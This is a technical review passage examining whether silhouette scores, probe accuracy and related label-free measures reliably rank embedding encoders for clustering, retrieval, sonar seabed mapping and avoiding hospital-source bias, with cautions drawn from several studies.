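Lowe and colleagues tested whether a silhouette score can predict how well clusters match the labels, so that people without labels could use it to judge clusters. They took encoders trained on ImageNet with five methods, one supervised and four self-supervised, and clustered the encoders' embeddings of 26 datasets using six versions of common algorithms. The datasets ranged from everyday objects to insects, tumour tissue and satellite images. They tuned the clustering only on ImageNet data.

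For each result, they compared the AMI with the silhouette score of the clusters the algorithm found. The two were strongly correlated, and more so when they computed the silhouette score after reducing the embeddings to 50 dimensions with UMAP. They conclude that the score can be a good proxy for cluster quality when labels are unavailable, although they note that earlier work had found it inconsistent.

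This is good evidence that very low silhouette scores after UMAP are a warning sign. It is weaker evidence that the score can be used to pick the best encoder for one dataset, because the correlation combines results across encoders and datasets. If all the encoders cluster handwritten digits well and insect species badly, both measures will be higher for digits, and the correlation will be strong even if silhouette scores don't show which encoder is best for insects. Measuring the correlation across encoders within each dataset would test whether the score can be used to rank them.

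Half of the clustering methods also received the true number of classes, which a user without labels wouldn't know. Lowe and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for partly trained encoders.

UMAP alters distances, but that matters less for ranking encoders than for describing the embedding. Most of the clustering algorithms worked on the UMAP output, so it is sensible to judge their clusters there. But a system that searches the original embeddings may perform quite differently. Lowe and colleagues also found that AMI was only weakly correlated with nearest-neighbour accuracy, so even a perfect proxy for AMI would be a poor predictor of classification accuracy.

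Clusters can also be clear but irrelevant to the user's task. For photographs of house numbers, the clusters matched the colour and font of the digits more closely than their numerical values.

*Label-free Monitoring of Self-Supervised Learning Progress* (2024) used clustering measures for the narrower purpose of following one encoder during training. It found that clusters gradually came to match the true classes, but cautioned that the approach probably works only for comparisons within one architecture. Leaving out the untrained network could greatly change the correlations between the clustering measures and probe accuracy. Including a single very poor encoder can make a measure look better at ranking than it is among the encoders a developer would seriously consider.

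### Predicting retrieval

Rottach, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *From Topology to Retrieval*, tried to predict how well 27 text encoders would retrieve relevant documents from 11 collections. They trained a random forest on 15 kinds of geometric measure of the embeddings, including the silhouette score of k-means clusters. On collections left out of training, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.70 with actual recall at 20, the share of all relevant documents that appear in the top 20 results.

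The best single measure in the study was effective rank, with a correlation of 0.47. Effective rank estimates how many directions the embeddings spread across. The study doesn't report a result for the silhouette score alone, so it doesn't show that the silhouette score can rank encoders for retrieval.

The 0.70 figure may also be too optimistic for a new encoder. Rottach and colleagues held out collections, but the same 27 encoders appeared in both training and test data. In another experiment, they could identify the encoder from the measures with 66% balanced accuracy, compared with 4% for always guessing the same one. The random forest may therefore have identified some encoders and predicted their usual performance, just as a probe can identify patients whose scans appear in both training and test data.

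Horsley, Pizarro and colleagues (2026) found in *How reliable is an embedding of the seabed?* that the two scores can rank encoders in opposite orders and can both miss a failure at retrieval. They used sonar images of a coral reef off Norway. The survey vehicle's passes overlapped, so 12,686 patches of seabed had at least two images, often from different directions. They compared DINOv3, which was trained on ordinary images, with BenthicDINO, which was trained on another kind of sonar, and with a simple 11-number description of texture.

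| Measure | DINOv3 | BenthicDINO | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score, five k-means clusters | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Probe AUC for coral | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Adjusted Rand index between clusters from different images of the same patches | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The difference in AUC between the two encoders is well within the margin of error, but the texture description clearly has the best silhouette score and the worst probe result. Its much smaller number of dimensions may explain part of its higher silhouette score. Someone mapping coral should prefer either encoder to the texture description.

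None of the three encoders would work for finding the same patch again. With DINOv3, the second image of a patch was among the ten nearest images only 0.32% of the time. The k-means clusters also changed almost completely when Horsley and colleagues used a different image of each patch, even though the usual check, rerunning k-means with a different random start, gave almost identical results (an adjusted Rand index of 0.996 for DINOv3). The study covers one survey and one label, but repeated images test retrieval directly, and neither score can replace that test.

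### When separation is the aim and when it is a fault

Researchers usually treat a higher score as better when the groups are object classes, but a high score can be a defect when they are subgroups. If an encoder's embeddings separate data by hospital, a diagnostic classifier trained on them may learn patterns specific to each hospital and fail at a new one.

*OOD-Probe* (2022) tested whether networks that encode more information about an image's source perform worse on new sources. It trained probes to predict properties such as a digit's rotation or a picture's artistic style, then compared the probes' accuracy with how well the networks classified images from sources absent from training. The correlations were generally positive on three datasets and mostly negative on the fourth, VLCS, which combines several photo collections. Encoding a digit's rotation may help a network correct for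 it, but encoding which collection a photograph came from is less likely to help, and hospital of origin is closer to the second case. Correlations on four datasets don't establish a rule for hospitals, but they are evidence against assuming that less source information is always better.

A developer who wants to avoid hospital information shouldn't choose an encoder by its silhouette score alone. Suppose two hospitals contribute equal amounts of data, and one encoder has a silhouette score of 0.01 for hospital and a probe accuracy of 95%, while another has 0.05 and 70%. The first has the lower silhouette score, but a later classifier could identify the hospital from its embeddings much more reliably. High accuracy on the main task doesn't rule out this kind of problem either. Horsley and colleagues cite a pathology study of the same tissue scanned on five machines. Changing the scanner distorted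 the distances between embeddings, although accuracy on later tasks held up.

For preference types, separation is usually the aim, because a system must assign each new user to a group before applying that group's reward model. A label-based silhouette is relevant if the system assigns users by distance, and probe accuracy is relevant if it uses a linear classifier. But the encoder with the highest score may have discarded differences within each group, as happened with the losses that produced the greatest class separation. If the developer later wants to split a group of users who like short answers into those who want code and those who want prose, an encoder with a lower score may work better.
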